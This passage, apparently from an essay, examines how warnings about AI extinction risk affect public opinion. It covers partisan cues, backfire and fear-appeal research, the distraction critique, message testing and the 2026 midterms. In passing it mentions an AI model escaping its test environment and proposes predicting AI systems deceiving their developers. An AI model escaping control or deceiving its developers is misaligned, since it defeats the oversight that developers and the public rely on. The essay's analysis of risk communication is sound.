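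Researchers could use Zaller's theory to distinguish party cues from some of these other causes. If people are following their leaders, the gap should be widest among those who follow politics closely and almost absent among those who don't. If the cause is young people's anxiety about jobs, the gap should shrink when people of the same age are compared, however closely they follow politics. Distrust of the administration is harder to separate from party cues, because attentive people also have stronger opinions about the administration. A change of president would be the best test. If a Democrat takes office and liberals become less worried while conservatives become more worried, AI itself is unlikely to be the reason.

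### An experiment using Trump's own words

Researchers could use Trump's remarks in September and November to repeat Barber and Pope's experiment on the topic of AI, which nobody seems to have done yet. They could show one random group of Republicans the "hoax" remark, another the "guardrails" remark and a third neither. They would then ask everyone how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction and whether they support mandatory safety testing.

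They should ask both questions because the first remark denies a danger and the second accepts a policy. Republicans who read the second might support testing without becoming more worried about extinction, which might be enough for a campaigner who only wants a testing law.

With three groups of 400 Republicans, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. Adding 1,200 Democrats would show whether Trump's remarks push them in the opposite direction. The combined sample could reliably detect a difference between the parties' reactions only if it was at least about 0.28 standard deviations.

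Many participants will have heard the remarks before, so the experiment would measure the effect of a reminder. Attentive Republicans may show little change because they already changed their minds in September. Researchers should therefore ask participants how closely they follow politics before showing them the remarks, and expect to learn most from those who don't follow it closely.

### Preparing a warning for both parties

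People planning a warning about AI risk can't control what a president says about it, but they can reduce the damage by recruiting messengers from both parties before releasing it. If Democrats speak first and Republicans join a month later, Republican voters may already see it as a Democratic issue. The organizers of the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence recruited supporters from both sides.

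Republicans who support regulation and Democrats who accept limits on it may be especially persuasive, for the same reason that an insider is when speaking against an employer's interest. In Cohen's experiment, students of both ideologies rated the generous welfare program 1.24 points higher than the harsh one when Republicans supported the programs. When Democrats supported them, the harsh program was rated somewhat higher, though that difference could be due to chance.

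Campaigners can also quote Trump's remark about guardrails to Republican audiences, as long as they include his condition about China. The remark is useful evidence that a loyal Republican can support some safety rules. Presenting it as an admission that AI could cause extinction would be dishonest, and also foolish, because anyone who remembers the word "hoax" will know he made no such admission.

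## Telling when a warning lowers belief instead of raising it

Campaigners who send a warning to both parties often worry that it will backfire, leaving one party less concerned than if nobody had sent it. People easily confuse backfire with two milder results, in which the warning changes nobody's mind or persuades one group and leaves another where it was. All three may look to the sender like a message that "didn't work on Republicans", but sending nothing would have been better only if the warning backfired.

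The table shows how each result would look in an experiment where a randomly chosen group gets a warning and then everyone estimates how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The averages are invented.

| Result | Democrats, no warning | Democrats, warning | Republicans, no warning | Republicans, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire among Republicans | 20% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| No effect | 20% | 20% | 16% | 16% |
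| Effect on Democrats only | 20% | 24% | 16% | 16% |

To test for backfire, researchers compare Republicans who received the warning with Republicans who didn't. A wider gap between the parties doesn't prove backfire, because the gap also grows from 4 points to 8 when the warning affects only Democrats. The one-sided shift in YouGov's polls looks most like the last row of the table, though the polls don't rule out backfire.

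An overall average can hide backfire too. If the experiment includes equal numbers from each party, the average in the backfire row is 18% with or without the warning, and a researcher who looked only at that average would report that the warning had no effect.

Comparing people with their own earlier answers can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose Republicans put the risk at 16% in January, and reassuring news then lowers the estimate to 12% among those who receive no warning and 14% among those who do. The warned group's estimate is lower than in January, but 2 points higher than it would have been without the warning.

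Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, define a message's effect on a person as the opinion they would hold after the message minus the opinion they would hold without it. A warning backfires for anyone whose difference is negative. Nobody can observe both opinions in the same person, so researchers work with averages. A negative average effect proves that the warning backfired for at least some people, but it may also have backfired for some when the average is positive. If a warning raises the estimates of 80% of readers by 5 points and lowers those of the other 20% by 5 points, the average still rises by 3 points.

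Guess and Coppock suggest two ways to look for such hidden cases. Researchers can examine people who disagreed with the message beforehand, since most theories predict backfire among them. They can also check whether answers vary more among people who received the message, as they should if some people moved up and others moved down. But answers also vary more if everyone moves in the same direction and some move further.

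### The experiments that found backfire

Nyhan and Reifler (2010) made the idea famous in *When Corrections Fail*. They gave undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some students, chosen at random, also read a correction. In the fall of 2005, 130 students read about a speech in which President George W. Bush implied that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. In the spring of 2006, another 197 read articles on several subjects, including Bush's claim that his tax cuts had raised government revenue. The table shows how many agreed with each false claim.

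| False claim | Conservatives, no correction | Conservatives, correction | Others, no correction | Others, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had the weapons just before the invasion (2005) | 32% | 64% | 22% | 13% |
| The tax cuts raised revenue (2006) | 36% | 67% | 31% | 28% |

Nyhan and Reifler think the conservatives mentally argued against the correction so hard that they ended up with more reasons for their original belief than they had before.

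These differences are large, but the groups were very small. The Iraq result comes from 33 conservatives, so a few different answers could have removed it. When Nyhan and Reifler tested the Iraq correction again in 2006, with a simpler article and question, it made conservatives *less* likely to believe the false claim. They suggest that the war may have mattered less to conservatives by then, or that the new wording left less room for argument.

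A correction of the false claim that Bush had banned stem cell research persuaded moderates and conservatives. It had no clear effect on liberals but did not backfire. Nyhan and Reifler also labeled the 2006 articles as coming from either the *New York Times* or Fox News, but the label had no detectable effect on how the corrections worked, perhaps because it was too easy to overlook.

An experiment on climate change comes closer to testing an extinction warning, because its message was about danger. Hart and Nisbet (2012), in *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*, recruited 240 adults at malls in rural upstate New York. Two-thirds of them read a news story about how climate change could spread diseases such as West Nile virus among people who work outdoors. The story included the names and photographs of eight farmers at risk, who lived nearby in half of the readers' versions and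 in Georgia or France in the other half. The remaining third of the participants read nothing.

Neither story changed average support for government action on climate change. But among those who read about the distant farmers, Democrats were more supportive and Republicans less supportive than members of their own party who read nothing. The story about local farmers barely changed Republicans' support. Hart and Nisbet found that Republicans identified less with the distant farmers than with the local ones, while Democrats identified with both about equally.

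Hart and Nisbet's study had a proper control group and meets the test for backfire, but only on support for regulation and taxes. They didn't report whether the story made Republicans think climate change was less dangerous. A Republican could finish it just as worried about disease but more annoyed at what looked like an argument for higher taxes. Only about 80 people, from all parties combined, read each version.

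### What larger experiments found

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people to learn which corrections backfire, leaving liberals or conservatives more convinced of the false claim. They found no backfire on any issue. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

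An earlier version of Wood and Porter's research covered 36 issues and found backfire on one, the same claim about Iraqi weapons. Wood told Poynter (2016) that the backfire appeared with a convoluted survey question but not with a simpler one. He and Porter still found that people accepted corrections of the other side more readily than corrections of their own, so partisanship weakened the effect of corrections but did not reverse it.

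Guess and Coppock tested evidence and arguments instead of corrections. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans soon after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016, when feelings about gun control were strong. Made-up research suggesting that gun control doesn't work lowered support for stricter laws by about 7 percentage points among people who had favored them, the group with the most reason to resist. In two other experiments, 1,170 people watched videos about the minimum wage and 683 read research on the death penalty. Of 24 estimated effects across the three experiments, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, and the exception was close to zero.

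Unreliable questions may explain many earlier reports of backfire. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10, then rate them again three weeks later. Only some participants saw corrections. In two experiments with 388 and 532 people, no claim showed more backfire among those who saw the correction than among those who didn't.

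Many people's belief in some claims rose after a correction, but mostly on questions that people answered inconsistently anyway. Less reliable questions had higher rates of apparent backfire, with a correlation of −0.61 between reliability and backfire in one experiment and −0.73 in the other. Someone who answers 3 one month and 6 the next for no particular reason will look like a case of backfire if a correction comes in between. In an earlier review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that 81% of reported backfire effects came from studies that measured the belief with a single question.

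Nyhan has also changed his mind. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he called the backfire effect "extremely rare in practice". He thinks false beliefs survive mainly because corrections seldom reach the people who need them and wear off while politicians keep repeating the false claims. More Americans accepted that Barack Obama was born in the United States after he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 the share had returned to its earlier level. Someone who surveys an audience only a year after a warning might mistake this kind of fading for a backfire.

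The evidence is now strongly against expecting backfire on factual beliefs, but there is somewhat more evidence of backfire on what people support or intend to do. Besides Hart and Nisbet's result, Guess and Coppock cite experiments from 2014 and 2015 in which correcting a vaccine myth made people already wary of vaccines less willing to be vaccinated. This evidence is mixed, however, since *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failed attempt to replicate a different vaccine backfire result from 2017.

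None of these experiments tested a warning about AI. An extinction warning is a forecast rather than a factual correction, so a reluctant listener has more room to dispute it. But most people have less at stake in their opinions about AI than partisans had in theirs about the Iraq War, so they have less reason to defend them. A few attendees lowered their estimates after Soares's Harvard event, but the event had no control group, so this isn't good evidence that the warning backfired.

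### When a catastrophe seems too unjust to be true

One theory is that a dire warning could lower belief in a risk by threatening people's sense that the world is fair. Many people believe that good things happen to those who deserve them, and a catastrophe that kills children along with everyone else contradicts this. People can protect that belief by deciding that the catastrophe isn't real.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested this theory on global warming in *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011). They first asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice." Everyone then read an article that began with the same scientific facts, but half of the articles ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions, such as new technology to reduce emissions (Association for Psychological Science,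 *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*). People who read the apocalyptic ending became more skeptical of global warming, especially if they strongly believed in a just world (Resilience, *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows*). Those who read about solutions became more open to believing in global warming.

In a second experiment, Feinberg and Willer tried to change how fair the world seemed to participants. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that 45 people unscrambled sentences saying either that justice will always prevail or that it often won't, then answered questions about climate change. The results again supported the theory.

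The evidence is thin. The second experiment had only 45 people in two groups, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. In the first, everyone read one of the two articles, so there was no comparison group without a message. That experiment can show that a hopeful ending works better than an apocalyptic one, but it is weaker evidence that the apocalyptic article was worse than no article. Ten years later, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) returned to the finding in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* and noted that psychologists disagree about how dire messages and solutions combine to affect belief.

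If the theory is right, extinction from AI should provoke more denial than global warming does, since everyone would die because of a few companies' decisions. The remedy takes little effort. After describing the danger, a messenger can suggest something people could do about it, such as requiring independent tests before a company releases a model.

### Science fiction and dates that pass

People may also dismiss a warning because it sounds like the plot of a film. Dismissal alone would leave their belief unchanged. The warning would lower belief only if it also made them doubt a risk they had taken seriously before. For example, someone uneasy about AI in weapons might hear talk of extinction and decide that all worries about AI come from movies. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

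A warning with a date, such as Coxon's reference to the end of the decade, can lower belief later. If nothing has happened by 2030, many people will remember it as a failed prediction, even though he wrote "could".

The closest experimental evidence comes from weather forecasts. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty for leaving them unsalted if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer aid advised them, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing.

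Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were either very common or very rare. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. So people seem to tolerate some false alarms, and forecasters can expect more cooperation if they give a probability along with their advice.

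This applies only partly to extinction warnings. On some nights the roads did freeze, so people could regain trust in the aid. But nobody will see an extinction warning come true and then take the next one more seriously. Anyone alive to judge past warnings will see that humanity survived after every one, whether the risk had been 0.1% or 30%.

What a forecaster said determines how much a catastrophe-free outcome should count against them. Suppose a listener starts out thinking it equally likely that the forecaster is right and that the risk is practically zero. The table uses Bayes' rule to update those odds after the forecast date passes without a catastrophe.

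| Forecast | Listener's confidence in the forecast afterward, from 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% chance within ten years | 47% |
| 70% chance within three years | 23% |
| Certain within three years | 0% |

A forecast like Hubinger's, of a little more than 10% within a decade, should therefore lose very little credibility if the decade passes safely. In practice it may lose much more, because listeners tend to forget the probability and remember only the date. Messengers can build a track record before then by predicting events that people would survive, such as an AI system escaping from a test or deceiving its developers. Listeners could check those predictions as often as the participants in the salt experiment checked the weather.

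### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

One respondent to a 2023 survey recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and saw no reason to worry 39 years later. Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults, recruited through Prolific, whether they agreed with the extinction statement and invited them to explain why. One researcher sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and a second checked the sorting. They counted only what people explicitly wrote, and one answer could fall under several themes.

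| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Only about ten people mentioned science fiction, which suggests that messengers who avoid the word "extinction" for fear of sounding like a film may be worrying too much. Many more objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and others brought up climate change, which isn't in the statement. Younger people were more likely than older ones to say other problems mattered more (43.3% versus 27.8%, with the group split at the median age of 30).

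Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI to risks such as nuclear war might provoke a backlash, but notes that its data can't show this. The survey had no control group, so disagreement with the statement isn't evidence that it backfired. A person may think AI is less urgent than nuclear war and still be as worried about AI as before. Nor does disagreeing with the statement mean thinking AI is safe. Several people who rejected the idea of extinction wanted companies to monitor AI carefully or feared that governments would misuse it.

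The researchers also caution that people may not know their real reasons. Someone might dislike the statement because it sounds alarmist or because people like them don't worry about AI, then find a respectable argument for rejecting it, as the students in Cohen's welfare experiment did. Others may have several reasons, and if the one they gave were answered, they would give another. A campaigner who reads that 21.6% think AI isn't a threat yet would do better to test the statement with and without a good argument about urgency than to assume the argument would persuade them.

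The survey also wasn't representative of the country, and its answers date from 2023. Fewer people might say "not yet" after the incidents of 2026.

### How to detect backfire early

The most useful precaution is to withhold the warning from some people at random. An organization with a mailing list can send the warning to a random half of its subscribers, survey everyone a few days later and then send it to the rest. Subscribers are not typical of the public, so the organization should also run a trial among groups that are likely to resist the message, and it should choose those groups in advance. If it checks ten groups afterward and the warning has no effect on any of them, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant fall in belief.

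The trial has to be large enough to detect a drop in belief. If individual estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the hypothetical drop among Republicans from 16% to 12% is 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 400 Republicans per group.

The survey should ask several questions about the risk, because careless answers partly cancel out. It should ask separately about support for regulation, since a warning seems more likely to backfire there than on belief. It should also hide its purpose as far as possible. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study, found signs of a backfire among left-wing participants. It raises the possibility that such results come from people guessing what the researchers expect and answering accordingly.

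Written comments can give an earlier hint than averages. If readers who were open to the subject start calling the messenger a salesman or a fantasist, the warning may be making the messenger less credible. Company leaders ran this risk with conservatives in the Engagious groups, who found them unconvincing. Angry replies on social media are poor evidence because they come from the few people who felt strongly enough to write, many of whom had probably rejected the idea before seeing the warning. The organization can settle the question by asking the same people for comments in both halves of the trial and counting how many dismiss the danger in each.

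If belief falls in the first survey, the organization has reason to pause and repeat the trial with new people, since most apparent backfires have disappeared on a second attempt. If belief falls again, the organization should change one thing at a time, starting with the messenger or the warning's ending, to learn which one caused the fall.

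## Telling when a warning is believed but changes little else

Even when a warning doesn't backfire, it can disappoint the people who issued it if listeners come to believe that AI could cause extinction but do nothing about it. Critics of the warnings worry instead that people who start thinking about extinction will stop thinking about the harm AI already does.

### The argument that extinction is a distraction

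In June 2023, about a month after the extinction statement, the journal *Nature* published an editorial asking people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The editors compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

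In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed harms they considered neglected, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers out of wages. They thought the distraction from these harms was already affecting policy. In the summer of 2023, AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Joe Biden, which Hanna and Bender called toothless and aimed at theoretical threats instead of real ones. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender was still making the argument in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' alarming claims draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

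These critics claim that extinction is a fantasy and that people can attend to it only by giving less attention to present harms, but either claim could be true without the other.

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the *Nature* editors overlooked a basic rule of safety, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they treat many patients for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one would be much worse. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) gave an early version of his reply to the editors, and *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) developed it.

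Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the seals in its rockets fail, and NASA officials dismissed the warning with disdain. NASA's managers were aiming for a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster per launch, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Even a 1-in-10-million chance of killing 8 billion people means an expected loss of 800 lives.

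Someone could abuse this rule by inventing a huge catastrophe with a tiny probability and demanding that everyone prepare for it. Price accepts that this concern is reasonable in general, but replies that the probabilities AI experts give are far from tiny. A skeptic therefore has to be extremely sure that the experts are wrong, and Price doubts that the editors of *Nature* had the expertise to be that sure.

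This answers the claim about the risk well but is less helpful with the claim about people. Price argues, as do Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, that governments should deal with present and future dangers together. But the critics could agree that people should care about both and still predict that they won't.

### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that prediction in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

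Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics. They didn't vary who gave the warning, so the experiments can't show whether the messenger matters.

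Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome is within ten years, and how significant it would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi didn't report the result for that study.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
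| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses.

The headlines clearly made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, about as much as if one reader in four had moved up one step. In Study 1, the same headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing present harms, the opposite of what the critics predict. Similarly, Brodeur and colleagues found that texts about AI's electricity use made people more pessimistic about its effect on humanity.

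The best evidence for the critics is the drop of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in Study 2. After reading about extinction, people thought present harms would matter less if they happened. The result narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051), and it didn't recur in Study 3, which was precise enough to make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. A simple average of the two studies gives a drop of about 0.15 points, which could be chance. So if extinction headlines do make present harms seem less important, the effect is probably very small.

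Participants in every group of Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This was true even of those who had read five headlines about the end of humanity.

These experiments settle less about the public debate than their size suggests. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinion once, just after people had read a few headlines, while the critics are worried about years of coverage. They ran the experiments in 2024, before the incidents and warnings of 2026. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could give high scores to all of them. Distraction is a problem when dangers compete for something scarce, such as space on a front page or time in a legislature, and the ratings involved no such competition.

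Hanna and Bender were especially concerned about policymakers, whose time is scarce. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers focused on safety at international meetings for two years, then moved away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit in 2025. It would be useful to know whether they did more about present harms as a result. If so, that would be evidence for the critics that no survey of the public could provide.

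### Why fear needs a remedy

People who believe a warning may be too frightened or discouraged to act on it. In the 1992 paper *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation for why some fear appeals fail. A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people do by scaring them.

In Witte's extended parallel process model, listeners first judge how serious the danger is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore it. If it scares them, they ask whether any action would prevent it and whether they could take that action themselves. People who answer yes to both try to control the danger. The others try to control their fear instead (Witte, 1995, *Generating Effective Risk Messages*). According to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, they do this by distancing themselves emotionally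 from the risk or denying it.

Psychologists call the belief that a remedy works "response efficacy" and the belief that one can carry it out "self-efficacy". A message about tetanus can easily encourage both beliefs, because a vaccine prevents the disease and most people can get to a clinic. The remedy for extinction risk from AI is usually a law or a treaty, and an individual can contribute only a vote or a letter. A listener may find the letter easy to write but doubt that it would make any difference.

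The evidence supports part of this theory. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled 248 samples, with 27,372 people, to compare those who received a frightening message with those who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they backfired. A warning about AI that offers no remedy is therefore more likely to be a wasted opportunity than to do harm.

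Fear rose by 1.00 standard deviations in the 71 samples where researchers measured it. Most samples had no such measure, so the comparison is rough, but frightening people seems much easier than changing what they think or do.

Adding more fear doesn't seem to help either. In 21 samples that compared at least three levels of fear, people who got the most frightening message responded about the same as those who got a moderately frightening one (a difference of −0.05). The estimate is imprecise, but it gives speakers little reason to describe how AI could kill everyone once they have said that it could. Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a habit. Writing to a legislator about a particular bill is more like a one-time action.

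In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) pooled 158 comparisons that measured intentions or behavior, with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had more effect when they told people that the remedy works, but telling people that they could carry it out had no detectable added effect. This result is tentative because only one study in a smaller set of experiments on efficacy had varied the two messages separately. If it is right, a campaigner should spend less time explaining how easy it is to email a senator and more time explaining why the bill would make AI safer.

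About 80% of the messages in that review were about health, so we should be careful about applying its averages to AI. The effect was 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for messages about vaccines, disease and weight, but only 0.06 for the environment. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear differences between topics, so the gap may not be real. If it is real, a plausible reason is that people who get screened for cancer lower their own risk, while one person giving up a car does almost nothing to the climate. Extinction from AI is much more like climate change in this respect.

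Most of these studies also do not measure behavior. A review of 54 articles, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found that frightening messages often improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening message made no difference to whether they did.

The focus groups that Engagious held in the summer of 2026 suggest some reasons people doubt remedies for AI risk. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures, such as government tests of AI systems or a required "kill switch", than to "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them incompetently. Some conservative men worried that rules for American companies would not restrain China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A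 messenger could have answered these doubts without saying more about the danger, by explaining who would inspect the companies, what would happen to one that cheated, and how China could be included.

### Which messages people say would move them

Support for regulation is easier to get than action. In Wilson's small pilot study, 56% of the people who read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation, and 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned. But they only had to answer a question to express that support.

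In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages about AI would get people to act. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI regulation. The other two work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to discredit warnings about it. But they had a strategy to defend, because Seismic's earlier research in five countries had already led them to favor messages about jobs and relationships.

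In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages, by picking the strongest and the weakest as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

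Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A ranking of messages doesn't show how well any of them works. Suppose 12% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs, 11% after reading about children and 10% after reading about extinction. The extinction message would rank last, but a campaigner who cares mainly about extinction would lose few signatures by using it. It would also rank last if the figures were 12%, 11% and 0%. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and didn't give participants a petition to sign, so their results fit both cases.

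People's predictions about themselves may also be wrong. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Warnings about job loss, the highest-ranked theme, could therefore lead more people to take classes than to write to Congress.

Trippenbach and colleagues think messages about extinction do badly partly because people avoid reminders of their own death. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI, and their ranking of messages doesn't fit the explanation very well. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet messages about them ranked above those about inequality and mental health, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions about fear appeals that mention death,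 and their data supported none of them.

It seems more likely that, as the paper also suggests, people engage less with dangers they can't connect to anything they know. People know from pictures of Hiroshima what a weapon can do, but they have never seen a machine take over the world. A messenger who wants to talk about catastrophe may therefore do well to warn about AI helping someone build a weapon, at least when speaking to conservatives.

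The researchers also looked at Google searches, which are closer to behavior than survey answers are. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023 but stayed low overall, and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Searches mostly follow the news, and searching for a term is far from political action. Still, the story of one death seems to have led more people to look up regulation than a warning about human extinction did.

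Trippenbach and colleagues propose using concern about present harms to win laws that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as mandatory testing before release, independent audits and liability for damage. Engagious similarly recommends starting with jobs and children, then discussing the model that escaped its test environment, and only then catastrophe. If this works, the critics are wrong about how the two concerns affect each other, because attention to present harms would help people who worry about extinction. But Trippenbach and colleagues admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing to prevent extinction.

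### What voters did in November 2026

The US elections of November 2026 gave voters a chance to act on their worries. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Jobs and children were also the strongest themes in the message test a year earlier. Candidates read polls and may have chosen these themes because they seemed popular, so the overlap doesn't prove that the themes move votes.

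The news outlet Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This may be because a resident who votes against a data center can expect to affect whether it gets built, while a vote for Congress has no such direct connection to human survival. A voter terrified of extinction might also have found that neither candidate mentioned it.

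Policy may still change, since legislators can respond to what voters believe about AI even if few voters chose a candidate because of it. Transformer also reported that campaign groups favoring AI safety did well, that the industry's groups did poorly, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The safety groups' success is weak evidence of their influence, because Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and any group that mostly backed Democrats would have looked successful.

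### Whether low salience means a warning has failed

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the warnings have failed or that people don't mean what they tell pollsters.

We should expect low salience for a risk like this, even among people who sincerely believe in it. Voters who can name only two issues will tend to name ones that affect them this month, such as rent or medical bills. Extinction has no set date, and most people can't see what they would do differently because of it. Even AI researchers, who have almost certainly heard the warnings, seldom named existential risk as their biggest worry in the University College London survey.

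A risk can also get little public attention because someone else is dealing with it. Nearly all voters want planes inspected, but few would call aviation safety a top issue, because regulators already handle it. Price points out that AI doesn't yet have institutions of this kind, so the public's lack of interest is more dangerous here than in aviation. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when voters pay little attention to an issue, policy depends mainly on politicians and organized interests. On AI, those interests include companies with a lot of money to spend.

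Whether low salience is a failure depends on what the warning was for. A scientist who wants the public to accept safety rules that Congress is already considering may only need people to believe the warning. An organizer who has to get Congress to start considering them needs people who will call, write and vote, and shouldn't take a rise in belief as a sign of progress.

An organizer can run an experiment to find out why a warning leads few people to act. They could send the warning alone to a random half of a mailing list, send the other half the same warning with a description of a bill and how it would reduce the danger, and count how many people in each half write to their representative. If the true rates are 2% and 3%, detecting the difference takes about 3,900 people in each half. A short survey of other subscribers, also randomly split between the two versions, could ask whether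 they think the danger is real and whether they think the bill would help.

If people believe in the danger but doubt the bill, the organizer should explain the bill better or find a better one. If they believe in both and still don't write, they probably have more pressing concerns, and the evidence on fear appeals suggests that a more frightening warning won't change that.

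## Reading the polls after the warnings of September 2026

Nobody could measure the effect of the September 2026 warnings by withholding the news from a random half of the United States, as an organizer can with a mailing list. Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Newton (2026) wrote in *The AI safety vibe shift* that existential risk had gone from a fringe obsession to the thing everyone was talking about. But people can talk about a danger without believing in it, so it takes polls to find out whether the warnings changed Americans' beliefs.

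### The order of events

OpenAI voiced its worries first, in a series of blog posts over the weekend of September 5 and 6. Newton took the posts seriously but called AI companies flawed messengers. Coxon resigned on September 8, and Evan Hubinger supported him the next day.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay proposing the joint slowdown that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

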